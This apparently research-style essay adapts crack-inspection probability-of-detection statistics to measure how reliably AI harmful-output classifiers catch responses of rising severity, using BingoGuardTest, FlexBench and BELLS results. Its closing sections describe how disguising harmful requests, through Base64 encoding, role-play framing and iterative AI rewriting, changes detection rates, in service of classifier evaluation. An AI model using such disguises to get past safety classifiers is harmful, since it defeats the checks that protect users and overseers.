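| 1 | 22 of 128 | 17.2% | 26.6% | 94 | 106 | 11.9% |
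| 2 | 188 of 302 | 62.3% | 58.9% | 124 | 114 | 57.4% |
| 3 | 270 of 299 | 90.3% | 85.0% | 45 | 29 | 87.0% |
| 4 | 234 of 259 | 90.3% | 95.7% | 11 | 25 | 86.8% |

The curve predicts 11 misses at level 4, but MD-Judge made 25. Even the curve's lower confidence bound, 94.2%, is well above MD-Judge's actual detection rate, because the bound assumes the logit shape is correct.

A goodness-of-fit test easily detects the problem. The deviance, which compares the fitted curve with a model that gives each level its own rate, is 28.8. With four levels and two fitted constants, the test has two degrees of freedom. If the fitted model were correct, the deviance would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time and would reach 28.8 less than one time in a million.

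As in the earlier ten-grade example, the curve has to keep rising after actual detection levels off, and none of the four standard link functions would change that. The fit also assumes that the severity levels are evenly spaced, which the rubric doesn't establish.

The level 1 data are the most doubtful, because level 1 is debatable as a category of harm. Refitting the curve without them raises the a90 to 3.50 and the a90/95 to 3.78, which is somewhat more cautious. But the curve still fits badly, with a deviance of 15.2 against a limit of 3.84, and it still mistakenly certifies level 4.

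Allowing a plateau greatly improves the fit, reducing the deviance from 28.8 to 2.1. The estimated plateau is 92%, with a 95% lower bound of about 89%. Because the true plateau could be below 90%, this model gives no a90/95, which agrees with the direct calculation. The exact plateau estimate is not very reliable, though, because the model uses three constants to describe four detection rates.

For a test like BingoGuardTest, it is better to report the direct bounds. The test has hundreds of responses at levels 2, 3 and 4, while the early crack trials had too few targets in each group. Fitting a curve across the levels adds little precision and, for MD-Judge, the curve is wrong at the most important level.

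The direct bounds assume that the responses are independent. Yin and colleagues mention 279 queries with more than one response in the test, so some of the 988 responses are versions of the same answer. If a classifier tends to catch or miss these together, the curve's bounds are too narrow, and so are the direct bounds wherever related responses share a severity level.

### A curve that runs off the scale, and a luckier one

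LlamaGuard3's rates correspond to 13, 140, 231 and 195 hits. Its fitted a90 is 4.53 and its a90/95 is 4.86. Both are beyond the top of the scale, so the correct report is that LlamaGuard3 didn't reach 90% detection at any level tested.

Printing "a90 = 4.5" would be misleading in another way, because it suggests that LlamaGuard3 would have caught a slightly more harmful response. The data don't support that, since the model flagged 77.3% of responses at level 3 and 75.3% at level 4, where the curve predicts 84.3%. Based on the level 4 results alone, the 95% upper bound on its detection rate is about 80%. The deviance is 43.5, so this curve fits even worse than MD-Judge's.

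BingoGuard-8B's results are strong. Its direct 95% lower bounds are about 71% at level 2, 92% at level 3 and 94% at level 4, which demonstrates 90% detection at the two highest levels but falls well short at level 2. All these figures are approximate because the model's rates don't convert to whole counts.

A curve fitted to the same rates has an a90 of about 2.7 and an a90/95 of about 2.8, which would also certify levels 3 and 4. But this curve also fails the goodness-of-fit test, with a deviance of about 17. It predicts two or three misses at level 4, where BingoGuard-8B made eight or nine. The error is harmless here only because the actual detection rate was comfortably above 90%. The same kind of error changes which levels are certified when a classifier is close to the required rate, as MD-Judge was.

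### Lower detection at the highest level

From level 3 to level 4, LlamaGuard2's detection rate fell by 7.8 percentage points, WildGuard's by 2.6, LlamaGuard3's by 2.0 and GPT-4o's by 0.1. This pattern is worrying for anyone hoping to use severity in place of crack size, because a classifier most needs to catch the worst outputs.

The evidence for a real fall is modest. If detection were equally likely at both levels, a difference as large as LlamaGuard2's would arise by chance about one time in twenty, and the other two differences are well within sampling error. The three falls aren't independent evidence, since every classifier judged the same responses, and unusually difficult level 4 responses could have lowered all three rates. But the results for these three classifiers also show no evidence of the continued rise that a logit curve assumes.

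Yin and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible. They examined WildGuard's and concluded that most of its harmful examples would fall into level 3 or 4 of their rubric, a weakness they attribute to datasets that label responses only as safe or unsafe. This would explain why WildGuard performed poorly on mild harm. It explains the fall from level 3 to level 4 less convincingly, since both levels were supposedly well represented. It is also hard to check for the two LlamaGuard models because, according to the paper, only WildGuard and BingoGuard-8B had public training data among the classifiers compared.

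The rubric may be part of the explanation, because some level 4 responses are serious without looking dangerous. In the intellectual property category, for example, level 4 includes uncited passages from books or song lyrics, which a classifier could score as safe. One published level 4 response quotes a white-supremacist slogan and then praises the power of words in cheerful, generic language. MD-Judge gave it only a 26% probability of being unsafe.

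Grading errors could have a similar effect. Suppose a classifier truly catches 96% of level 4 responses and 60% of level 2 responses, but 15% of the responses labeled level 4 belong at level 2. Its measured rate at level 4 would be 0.85 × 96% + 0.15 × 60%, or 90.6%, which is almost exactly MD-Judge's rate. This example may overstate the effect, since the agreement figures suggest that errors of one level are more common than errors of two. Still, the test can't distinguish a plateau in the classifier's detection rate from mistakes in the labels.

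Detection does not always fall at the highest severity level. ShieldGemma and BingoGuard-8B both had higher detection rates at level 4 than at level 3. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tested classifiers against adversarial attacks, found that attacks succeeded less often in the higher-risk categories of the EU AI Act, and suggests that this is because the risks there are clearer. But that comparison assigns severity by legal category rather than by individual response, so a mild answer about a high-risk use would count as high severity.

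### Severity-graded tests of newer classifiers

More recent classifiers have better overall scores, but severity-graded results for them are hard to find. Ovalle and colleagues report that the Iris classifier caught 93.2% of harmful responses at the 5% false-alarm limit, but they don't break this down by severity. They also found that many models now score above 95% on several public benchmarks, so a single average is even less useful for telling good classifiers apart.

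In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 classifiers on harmful text in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The best were Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with average F1 scores of about 82%. Four of the six harm categories have two severity levels, but the main results combine them. Even separate results wouldn't be enough to test the shape of a curve, because a logit line passes exactly through any two detection rates.

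Microsoft's production filter, Azure AI Content Safety, did poorly in a test in which people graded responses as Safe, Low, Medium or High. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, collected 1,250 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, of which people graded 46 as Medium or High. When the filter checked only the responses, it missed 30 of the 46, a detection rate of 35% with a 95% upper bound of about 48%. The filter uses the same four grades and blocks anything it rates Medium or above, so some of the misses may be responses that people graded Medium and the filter rated Low. The result combines Medium with High, so it doesn't show whether the filter caught High responses more often than Medium ones.

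The best information about a newer classifier has to be worked out indirectly. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built FlexBench, a benchmark with 2,000 graded responses: 1,000 Benign and 250 each at Low, Moderate, High and Extreme. They scored each classifier under three definitions of "harmful". The strict definition includes Low and above, the moderate one starts at Moderate, and the loose one includes only High and Extreme.

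In its stricter mode, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had F1 scores of 68.97%, 79.40% and 77.46% under the three definitions. Its flags were the same each time, so the differences between the scores contain information about each tier. If it flagged F responses in total, and H responses count as harmful, then the number of harmful responses caught is

F1 × (F + H) / 2,

where H is 1,000, 750 or 500. Subtracting the loose result from the moderate one leaves the number caught in the Moderate tier alone:

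0.7940 × (F + 750) / 2 − 0.7746 × (F + 500) / 2 = 104.1 + 0.0097F.

F is unknown, but it has limits. Qwen3Guard can't have flagged fewer than zero Benign responses or more than all 500 High and Extreme ones, which puts F between about 526 and 791. The published scores are averages over three runs, so the resulting rates are approximate:

| Tier | Caught by Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|
| Low | 2% to 8% |
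| Moderate | about 44% |
| High and Extreme together | 80% to 100% |

Detection still rises steeply with severity, as it did for the older classifiers. The wide range in the last row depends on false alarms. Qwen3Guard could have caught 90% of the High and Extreme responses only if it also flagged about 9% of the Benign ones. If it flagged no Benign responses, it caught 80%.

The same calculation for LlamaGuard3 gives 64% to 75% for High and Extreme together. This agrees reasonably well with the 75% to 77% that LlamaGuard3 achieved at the top two levels of BingoGuardTest, which is a useful check because other people graded those responses with another rubric.

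None of FlexBench's three definitions separates High from Extreme, so the scores can't show whether Qwen3Guard's detection rate keeps rising, levels off or falls between these two tiers. The number of hits in each would show which.

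## Whether harm severity can stand in for crack size

Separate counts for High and Extreme would show how detection changes between those two grades, but not whether the grades measure harm well enough to form the axis of a curve. The Department of Defense handbook requires a size that the tester can define explicitly and measure unambiguously. Crack size can mean length, depth or area, all of which the handbook's appendix on eddy-current inspection covers, but an instrument can measure any of them. The handbook also warns about ordinal variables, whose values have an order but no fixed distance between them, and harm grades are usually ordinal.

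### Order, distance and zero

Scales differ in how much their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as mild, moderate, serious and extreme, can use any numbers that keep the order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but the zero point is arbitrary. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, so it makes sense to say that one crack is twice as long as another.

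A logit curve in *a* needs at least an interval scale, such as temperature, where switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the number reported for a90 but not the temperature it refers to. A curve in ln *a* needs a ratio scale, because moving the zero changes the spacing of the logarithms. With ordinal grades, either curve depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the grades.

The results for BingoGuard-8B, the Salesforce team's classifier, show how much this matters. Someone who thinks that each level is twice as harmful as the one below could number the four levels 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Refitting the same approximate hits and misses gives a different answer:

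| | Numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 | Numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted a90 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Where a90 falls between levels 2 and 3 | 69% of the way | 85% of the way |
| Wald a90/95 | 2.8 | 4.03 |
| Number given to level 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Does the curve certify level 3? | Yes | No, narrowly |
| Direct 95% lower bound at level 3 | about 92% | about 92% |

The classifier's responses are the same in both columns, and level 3 passes the direct test in both. The curve's result for level 3 differs only because the levels are numbered differently.

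### What grading errors do to a90

Suppose that severity really is a number, but graders measure it imperfectly. A classifier flags an output if its severity exceeds a limit that varies from output to output, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5. If the variation is normal, then

POD(*x*) = Φ((*x* − 2) / 0.5),

and the true a90 is 2 + 1.282 × 0.5, or 2.64.

The outputs in the test have an average severity of 2.5, with an SD of 1, and the graders' errors have an SD of 0.5. The analyst sees only the grade *g*. The share of the variance in grades that comes from real differences in severity is 1² / (1² + 0.5²), or 0.8. Among outputs with grade *g*, the true severity therefore averages 2.5 + 0.8(*g* − 2.5), with a variance of 0.8 × 0.5², or 0.2. That variance adds to the variance of the classifier's own limit:

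POD(*g*) = Φ((0.8*g* − 1.5) / √(0.25 + 0.2))

This reaches 90% when 0.8*g* = 1.5 + 1.282 × 0.671, so the apparent a90 is 2.95. The errors flatten the curve, lower its midpoint slightly from 2 to 1.88, and raise its 90% point by 0.3.

Here the error makes the classifier look worse than it is, which is at least the safe direction. But the result depends on the mix of outputs in the test. Write *m* for their average severity, *t* and *s* for the mean and SD of the classifier's limit, *e* for the SD of the grading error and *r* for the 0.8. Then

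apparent a90 = *m* + [*t* − *m* + 1.282√(*s*² + *r*·*e*²)] / *r*.

With the other numbers unchanged, the bias reverses once the average severity passes about 3.7. At an average of 4.5, the apparent a90 is 2.45, which makes the classifier look better than it is. When most outputs in the test set are extreme, an output with a low grade is often a severe one that the graders underrated, and the classifier catches it. A tester who uses mostly extreme outputs to get a tight bound at the top of the scale could introduce this bias.

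Using more graders per output reduces the bias, whereas testing more outputs only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Averaging four grades with independent errors halves the error and lowers the apparent a90 in the original example from 2.95 to 2.73. Averaging won't remove errors that the graders share. For example, four people who can't tell a working chemical synthesis from a broken one will probably all overrate the broken one.

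### Ways of grading harm

An expert rubric, like the one used for BingoGuardTest, gives each severity level a written definition. This makes results easy to use, because a company can require its classifier to catch everything at level 3. But the levels are ordinal, so the gaps between them may not be equal, and BingoGuardTest's annotators agreed only moderately on which level to assign.

Comparing two outputs is often easier than grading one. The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into a scale by giving each item a severity *s* and assuming that

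P(*i* judged worse than *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))).

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) applies this to 18 harms and four reference outcomes. AI models judged all 231 pairs, using five wordings of the question and both orders of the options. Leaving out any one wording, or reversing the order, hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation of at least 0.96). These checks measure whether the AI judges agree with themselves, but not whether they agree with people or with each other.

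The model's severity scale has no absolute zero, since adding a constant to every severity leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A tester could therefore use the scale in a logit curve, but not in one that takes the logarithm of severity. Reference outcomes help because "90% detection for anything worse than outcome X" is easier for readers to understand than "a90 = 1.3."

The distances are harder to interpret because a Bradley–Terry gap reflects how reliably judges pick the worse item, not how much worse it is. Nearly everyone would judge a plan to kill two people worse than the same plan to kill one, so the gap between them would be very large. If the judges are unanimous, the best-fitting gap is infinite, for the same reason that a detection curve has no finite slope when the hits and misses separate completely.

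Rankings preserve even less information. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), people compared three models' answers to the same prompt, rating harmless answers 0 and ranking the harmful ones, with 3 for the most harmful. The instructions forbade ties, even between answers close in harmfulness. A 3 for one prompt may therefore be milder than a 1 for another, so the ranks are useful for comparing models but can't stand in for crack size.

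Other methods score the dangerous detail in a response. *HarmProfile* (2026) reports average scores on StrongREJECT, a rubric that gives refusals zero and grades other responses on how specific and convincing they are. It also uses GPT-4o-mini to compare pairs of responses, defining "more harmful" as giving more actionable dangerous information. Scoring detail has the advantage that graders can check for it in the text itself. But a complete, convincing guide to shoplifting would score higher on StrongREJECT than a vague one to making nerve gas, so detail is probably best treated as one component of severity.

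Estimates of real-world consequences, in deaths or dollars, would give a ratio scale, but they would be mostly guesswork because the harm from one response depends on who reads it, what they do next and what they could have found elsewhere. A ratio scale also doesn't guarantee a useful axis. Money is a ratio scale, but Thomas Kwa, in a January post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between what a freelance software task paid and whether its model could do it.

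### One scale for unlike harms

Level 4 of BingoGuardTest includes both instructions for nuclear weapons and uncited song lyrics. A single curve treats these as harms of the same size, which almost nobody believes. Testing each topic separately avoids the comparison but leaves too few responses in each group. Split across eleven topics and four levels, the 988 responses average about 22 per group. Even a classifier that caught all 22 wouldn't have demonstrated 90% detection, which takes at least 29 responses with no misses.

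Comparing harms across topics could put them all on one scale. The *HarmProfile* judge prompt can't do this, because it compares only responses to requests in the same category. The Bradley–Terry study compared every harm with every other, so its scale connects them. But the fitting procedure returns a single scale even when none exists. One judge might care most about the number of people affected, and another about how badly each person suffers. Majorities can then form a cycle, in which A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. No set of severity scores can reproduce a cycle, so a tester should count the cycles before trusting the scale.

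Even people who agree on every fact can disagree about how to rank harms by severity. A reply that publishes someone's home address might be almost certain to hurt one person, while a partial recipe for a pathogen would almost always cause no harm but might kill thousands. Ranking them requires a judgment about how to weigh probability against scale. A developer can make and publish that judgment, but it is a policy choice, and another developer's a90 may rest on a different one.

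### Time horizons as a precedent

METR already reports AI performance as a curve over an outside scale, although it measures what AI systems can do instead of what classifiers catch. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits each agent's successes and failures with

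ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β(ln *h* − ln *t*),

where *t* is the human time and *h* is the "50% time horizon," the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is the logit curve in ln *a* with its direction reversed, since longer tasks are harder and longer cracks are easier to find. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

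The time horizons of AI models have grown quickly. METR revised its task suite in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

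*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) offers the most useful criticism of METR's formula for anyone planning a severity curve. The formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, assuming only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer, and found that it barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

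A rough version of their check can be applied to BingoGuardTest. Averaged over the seven classifiers, the logit of the detection rate rises by 2.3 from level 1 to level 2 and by 1.7 from level 2 to level 3, but does not rise from level 3 to level 4. A straight line could fit these averages only if levels 3 and 4 were given the same number.

Errors in the human times are another weakness. In a March analysis of its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks nobody had completed, METR used estimated times, 80% of which fall within a factor of four. To gauge the effect of these errors, METR added noise to the times, recorded how the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to no noise. The results suggested that correcting for the noise would generally lengthen the 80% horizons and would cut the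 strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% plausible. Noisy severity grades can also push a90 in either direction, but a tester who has several grades for each output can estimate the noise and try the same correction.

These errors affect trends less than they affect the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a systematic error as large as the differences between human workers changed horizons by a factor of 2.3, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that affects every model alike mostly cancels out in comparisons between models. For the same reason, a comparison of two classifiers on the same graded outputs is more reliable than either classifier's a90.

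Other critics doubt that the horizons describe real work. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% figures are about ten times too high even on METR's own data, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

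METR had conceded much of this in January. Kwa wrote that the horizons are imprecise, that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, and that, given enough tasks, a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer would be better than the logistic one. He stood by the long-run trend. He also noted that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty for an AI depending on the kind of work. Similarly, even with a perfect scale of harm, a classifier could have different detection curves for self-harm and for weapons.

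Task time is still much easier to measure than harm. METR can time a person doing a task, check whether they succeed, and repeat the measurement with someone else. The result is in minutes, a scale with a true zero. Testers can't release a harmful response to see how much damage it does, and if damage did follow, it would be hard to say how much the response had contributed. Every harm value is therefore an expert's estimate or something weaker. For task time, Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's tasks rely on an expert's value because measured times were missing or unusable.

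### What an ordinal scale still allows

A tester can avoid the spacing problem by calculating a separate confidence bound for each level. The simplest procedure starts at the highest level, checks for 90% detection with 95% confidence, and moves down one level at a time until the classifier fails. The result is the last level passed, which is the ordinal counterpart of a90/95 and doesn't change if the levels are renumbered in the same order. Because the order is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure, the chance of wrongly certifying any level is at most 5%. Testing four levels independently and reporting every pass could raise that chance to about 19%.

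BingoGuard-8B is certified for "level 3 and above." MD-Judge fails at level 4, so it gets no certification. A classifier that passed at level 3 but failed at level 4 would also get none, which seems right if the purpose is to catch the worst outputs.

Isotonic regression goes slightly further by assuming that detection never falls as severity rises. It uses the order of the severity levels but not the numbers attached to them. It keeps the observed rates where they rise and pools neighboring levels where they fall. LlamaGuard3's rate fell slightly from level 3 to level 4, so the method gives both levels their combined rate of 76.3%.

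Assuming that detection never falls as severity rises can also tighten a bound. The rate at level 4 would then be at least as high as the combined rate for levels 3 and 4, so detections at level 3 count as evidence about level 4. Pooling the two levels raises MD-Judge's lower bound at level 4 from 86.8% to about 88%. But several classifiers had lower detection rates at level 4, and if that drop is real, pooling would hide it at the level where it matters most. The top level should have enough outputs to pass without pooling.

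The number of outputs needed depends on the detection rate required. Demonstrating 99% detection takes 299 outputs without a miss, since a classifier with a detection rate of exactly 99% would catch all 299 just under 5% of the time (0.99^299). Kwa gives nearly the same figure for METR, about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and adds that far fewer than 1% of the labels can be wrong. If 2% of the outputs labeled "extreme" are actually harmless, a classifier that judges every output correctly will score 98% and fail.

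## Trials in which size is not the only cause of detection

Even 299 correctly graded outputs can mislead if they are all alike in some other way. A classifier that reliably flags an extreme output in plain English may miss an equally extreme one in Tamil, or in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A curve over severity assigns both outputs the same probability of detection, just as a curve over length does for all 4 mm cracks. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* says that differences between cracks of the same length are usually the largest source of variation in crack inspection, and that a trial that omits an important source of variation can overstate the detection of small cracks.

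### Five inspectors and 105 simulated cracks

*Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, by Xia, Meeker, Gray and Li, measures how much each source of variation matters in one kind of X-ray inspection. The researchers simulated images of a weld, with 105 cracks in total and at most three per image. Five inspectors examined every image twice, about a week apart, which gave 1,050 hits and misses.

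The researchers measured crack size by depth, but several other factors also affected detection. Narrow cracks were harder to see at any thickness of metal. A shallow crack that was obvious in a thin part of the weld could be invisible in a thick part, and the weld's uneven surface made the smallest cracks hard to distinguish. Turning a very narrow crack by a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam can keep it from showing up in the image at all, so even an attentive inspector would miss it.

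The statistical model gives every inspection its own limit, *Y*, which is the depth of crack that the inspector would only just detect:

*Y* = μ + τ + δ + γ + ε

The average limit is μ. The term τ raises or lowers the limit for a particular crack, δ does so for a particular inspector, and γ allows for an inspector who has special trouble with one crack. The term ε changes from one look to the next. The inspector scores a hit if the crack is at least as deep as the limit *Y*. The model treats τ, δ and γ as random effects drawn from normal distributions with a mean of zero, and the main aim is to estimate how widely each one varies.

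The estimate of μ was 33.41 microns (thousandths of a millimeter). The SDs were very unequal:

| Source of variation | SD, microns | 95% interval | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack (τ) | 14.85 | 11.3 to 20.2 | 91% |
| Inspector (δ) | 4.12 | 1.6 to 16.1 | 7% |
| Crack and inspector together (γ) | 0.78 | 0.04 to 2.4 | under 1% |
| Repeat look (ε) | 2.09 | 1.2 to 3.6 | 2% |

Each inspector's results were quite consistent, and the cracks differed greatly. The interval for inspectors is wide because there were only five, two of them inexperienced.

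For a typical crack and a typical inspector, the three random effects are zero and only the repeat-look variation remains:

a90 = 33.41 + 1.282 × 2.09 = 36.1 microns

For a crack and an inspector chosen at random, all four variances add up. The combined SD is √(14.85² + 4.12² + 0.78² + 2.09²), or 15.57, so

a90 = 33.41 + 1.282 × 15.57 = 53.4 microns.

Both figures come from the same trial. The second is the conventional one, because an engineer doesn't know in advance whether the next crack will be typical. It is almost 50% larger because the average curve includes cracks that are hard to see and so rises more slowly.

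The average curve can give a false picture of individual cracks. It puts the probability of detecting a 40-micron crack at 66%, but under the fitted model, a typical inspector would detect about 60% of these cracks at least nine times out of ten and miss about 27% of them at least nine times out of ten. Only the remaining 13% have a detection probability between 10% and 90%.

Each inspector also has a different curve. The curves for two of the five inspectors were about 6 microns apart, so the average curve overstates the weaker inspector's performance. For a developer testing a single classifier, as for an engineer with a single inspector, the average over other classifiers is irrelevant, but the variation between targets remains. Viewing conditions also affected detection. Inspectors who chose their own brightness settings missed far more cracks, so the researchers had to redo the viewing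 with fixed settings.

### Looking at the same crack again

The 1,050 results in the X-ray trial are much less informative than 1,050 results from different cracks would be. *MIL-HDBK-1823A*, the Department of Defense handbook, explains why with a barrel of red and green apples. Someone who wants to know the proportion of red apples draws one at random, and five inspectors agree that it is red. The other four opinions add nothing to what the first revealed about the barrel. In Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections*, a later inspector calls the apple green. The disagreement is useful because it reveals a problem with the inspectors, but the proportion of red apples is as uncertain as before.

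The same article describes the common mistake of assuming that repeated inspections are independent. If one inspection misses 10% of cracks, adding a second raises the detection rate from 90% to 99% only if the two results are independent, so that the second misses just 10% of the cracks that the first missed.

The X-ray estimates show that inspection results can be far from independent. A crack 53.4 microns deep has an average detection probability of 90%. Under the fitted model, a second look raises this to only about 91% if the same inspector does it and about 93% if a different inspector does, because most of the cracks that the first inspector missed are hard for everyone to detect.

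Paraphrases of a harmful request have the same weakness. Suppose a tester writes 30 requests, rewords each of them ten ways, and collects 300 harmful responses. If the classifier's results for two versions of the same request have a correlation of ρ, the 300 responses give an estimate of the average detection rate about as precise as

300 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 41. Writing more paraphrases barely helps, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 30/0.7, or 43. Both figures are far short of the 299 needed to demonstrate 99% detection, so this tester needs more requests.

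Paraphrases are still useful because they show whether the classifier's decision depends on wording. Without them, a tester can't separate variation between requests from variation between versions of one request.

An analyst can also avoid the problem by keeping only one number per target. Sensors fixed to an aircraft or a pipeline take many readings of one crack as it grows. One method in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* keeps only the crack's length when the sensor first detected it. In one of the paper's trials, 13 cracks were first detected at lengths of 4.35 to 6.50 mm, with a mean of 5.43 mm and an SD of 0.68 mm. Fitting a normal distribution to these lengths gives an a90 of 6.3 mm and an a90/95 of 6.9 mm.

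A classifier tester could write a response to each request at every severity level and record the lowest level that the classifier flags. This gives one independent result per request if the requests are unrelated. The method assumes that the classifier would flag every more severe version, which is doubtful because some classifiers were less likely to flag responses at the highest level of BingoGuardTest.

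### Trials of AI crack detectors

Variation between targets has also caused problems in POD trials of machine-learned detectors. In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to find cracks in ultrasonic scans of a welded steel pipe. They tested it against three experienced inspectors on 200 images, 86 of which contained cracks.

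The network found every crack and raised no false alarms. The inspectors reached 90% detection at 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm, with 917, 36 and 2 false alarms. Because the network had no misses, the regression had no solution, so the researchers added 30 artificial misses at a crack size of zero to every set of results. They then reported the smallest crack the network found, 0.9 mm, instead of an a90/95.

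All 86 cracks came from three real ones. Software copied their signals, scaled them down to imitate smaller cracks, and inserted them elsewhere in the scan. If the 86 images were independent, finding all of them would put the 95% lower bound on the detection rate at 96.6%. If they counted as only three independent cracks, the bound would be 37%. The right bound is probably between the two, since the copies differed in strength and background, but it can't be determined from these data. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that three cracks can't represent the natural variety, and don't expect the network in its current form to work on cracks in general.

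The steel-bridge study of August 2026 has a much better set of targets, with 239 photographs from real inspections. Its overall curve puts a90 at about 117 mm, but Kompanets and colleagues also measured the resolution of each photograph, *r*, in pixels per millimeter of steel, and added it to the equation:

ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = −3.446 + 0.881 ln *a* + 1.058 ln *r*

Doubling the resolution multiplies the odds of detection by 2.08, while doubling the crack length multiplies them by 1.84. Camera distance therefore mattered at least as much as crack length.

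| Resolution, pixels per mm | Chance of detecting a 50 mm crack | a90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 61% | 372 mm |
| 3 | 76% | 162 mm |
| 17 | 95% | 20 mm |

Adding resolution improved the fit by far more than chance would explain (twice the gain in log-likelihood was 69.66, against a limit of 3.84). The original a90 of 117 mm was a fair description of that collection of photographs, but an engineer who flew a drone closer to the bridge or farther away would get a very different result from the same network.

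The engineer can also control resolution. Kompanets and colleagues conclude that their network needs more than 3 pixels per millimeter to outperform conventional inspection, so an operator can reject any photograph below that. A company running a classifier could similarly refuse to serve languages in which it hasn't tested the classifier, but it has much less control over how users phrase their requests.

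### Severity and disguise in classifier tests

The BELLS benchmark varies severity and disguise separately, which makes it the closest equivalent to the bridge study for classifiers. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) collected 990 plain requests, divided equally among benign, borderline and harmful, and produced more than 5,000 disguised versions. Some were encoded, for example in Base64, some used role-play or a story as cover, and others were rewritten repeatedly by an AI attacker to get past a model's refusals. The classifiers read only the request, so the results apply to harmful-output classifiers only by analogy.

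For seven of the systems, the table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each one caught. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large are general-purpose models, which the researchers asked to label each request as harmful or benign. The other three are products sold or released as safeguards.

| System | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.2 | 79.9 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9 | 54.5 |
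| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| NeMo | 86.2 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4 | 60.5 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0 | 64.4 |

(The paper's own table appears to have the two column headings swapped. Its separate results for plain requests on each topic match the column labeled as adversarial.)

These tests are from early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the direction of the effect is more interesting because it varied by system. Disguise lowered Mistral Large's detection rate by more than 20 percentage points, left GPT-4's almost unchanged, and raised LLM Guard's from nearly zero to 80%, so no standard correction for disguise could work for all of them.

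LLM Guard's result looks less absurd given that it and Prompt Guard both specialize in spotting attacks, and the team tested them on a broader job. A companion post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that some systems flagged any request written in a familiar jailbreak template, including one for a hot chocolate recipe. It also gives LLM Guard's detection rate on simple encodings such as Base64 as 0%. A curve over severity fitted to the two systems' results on disguised requests would therefore mostly measure how they respond to the disguises.

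Topic also made a large difference. GPT-4 caught 100% of plain harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 70% of those about disinformation and 30% of those seeking expert advice. Meta's Llama Guard 4 ranged from 43% on privacy to 87% on fraud. With only about 30 requests per topic, even a perfect score demonstrates a detection rate only a little above 90%. "Harmful" was also a single grade, so a harmful request for expert advice may have been less severe than a request about nerve gas. Separating the effects of topic and severity would require finer grades.

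*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor published in June, compared 33 newer systems. The best specialized classifiers now match the best general-purpose models at moderating content, with detection rates of 93% to 96%. On disguised requests, general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets. The content-moderation test deliberately leaves out borderline cases, so it has no severity axis.

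*BELLS-O* also contains many related items. The 6,406 items in its main set of disguised requests come from 720 original requests, each in up to nine versions, and 100 of the originals are benign. This design is excellent for comparing disguises, because if the classifier catches the plain version of a request and misses the encoded one, the difference can't be due to the topic. The number of original requests matters much more than the number of items for estimating an overall detection rate.

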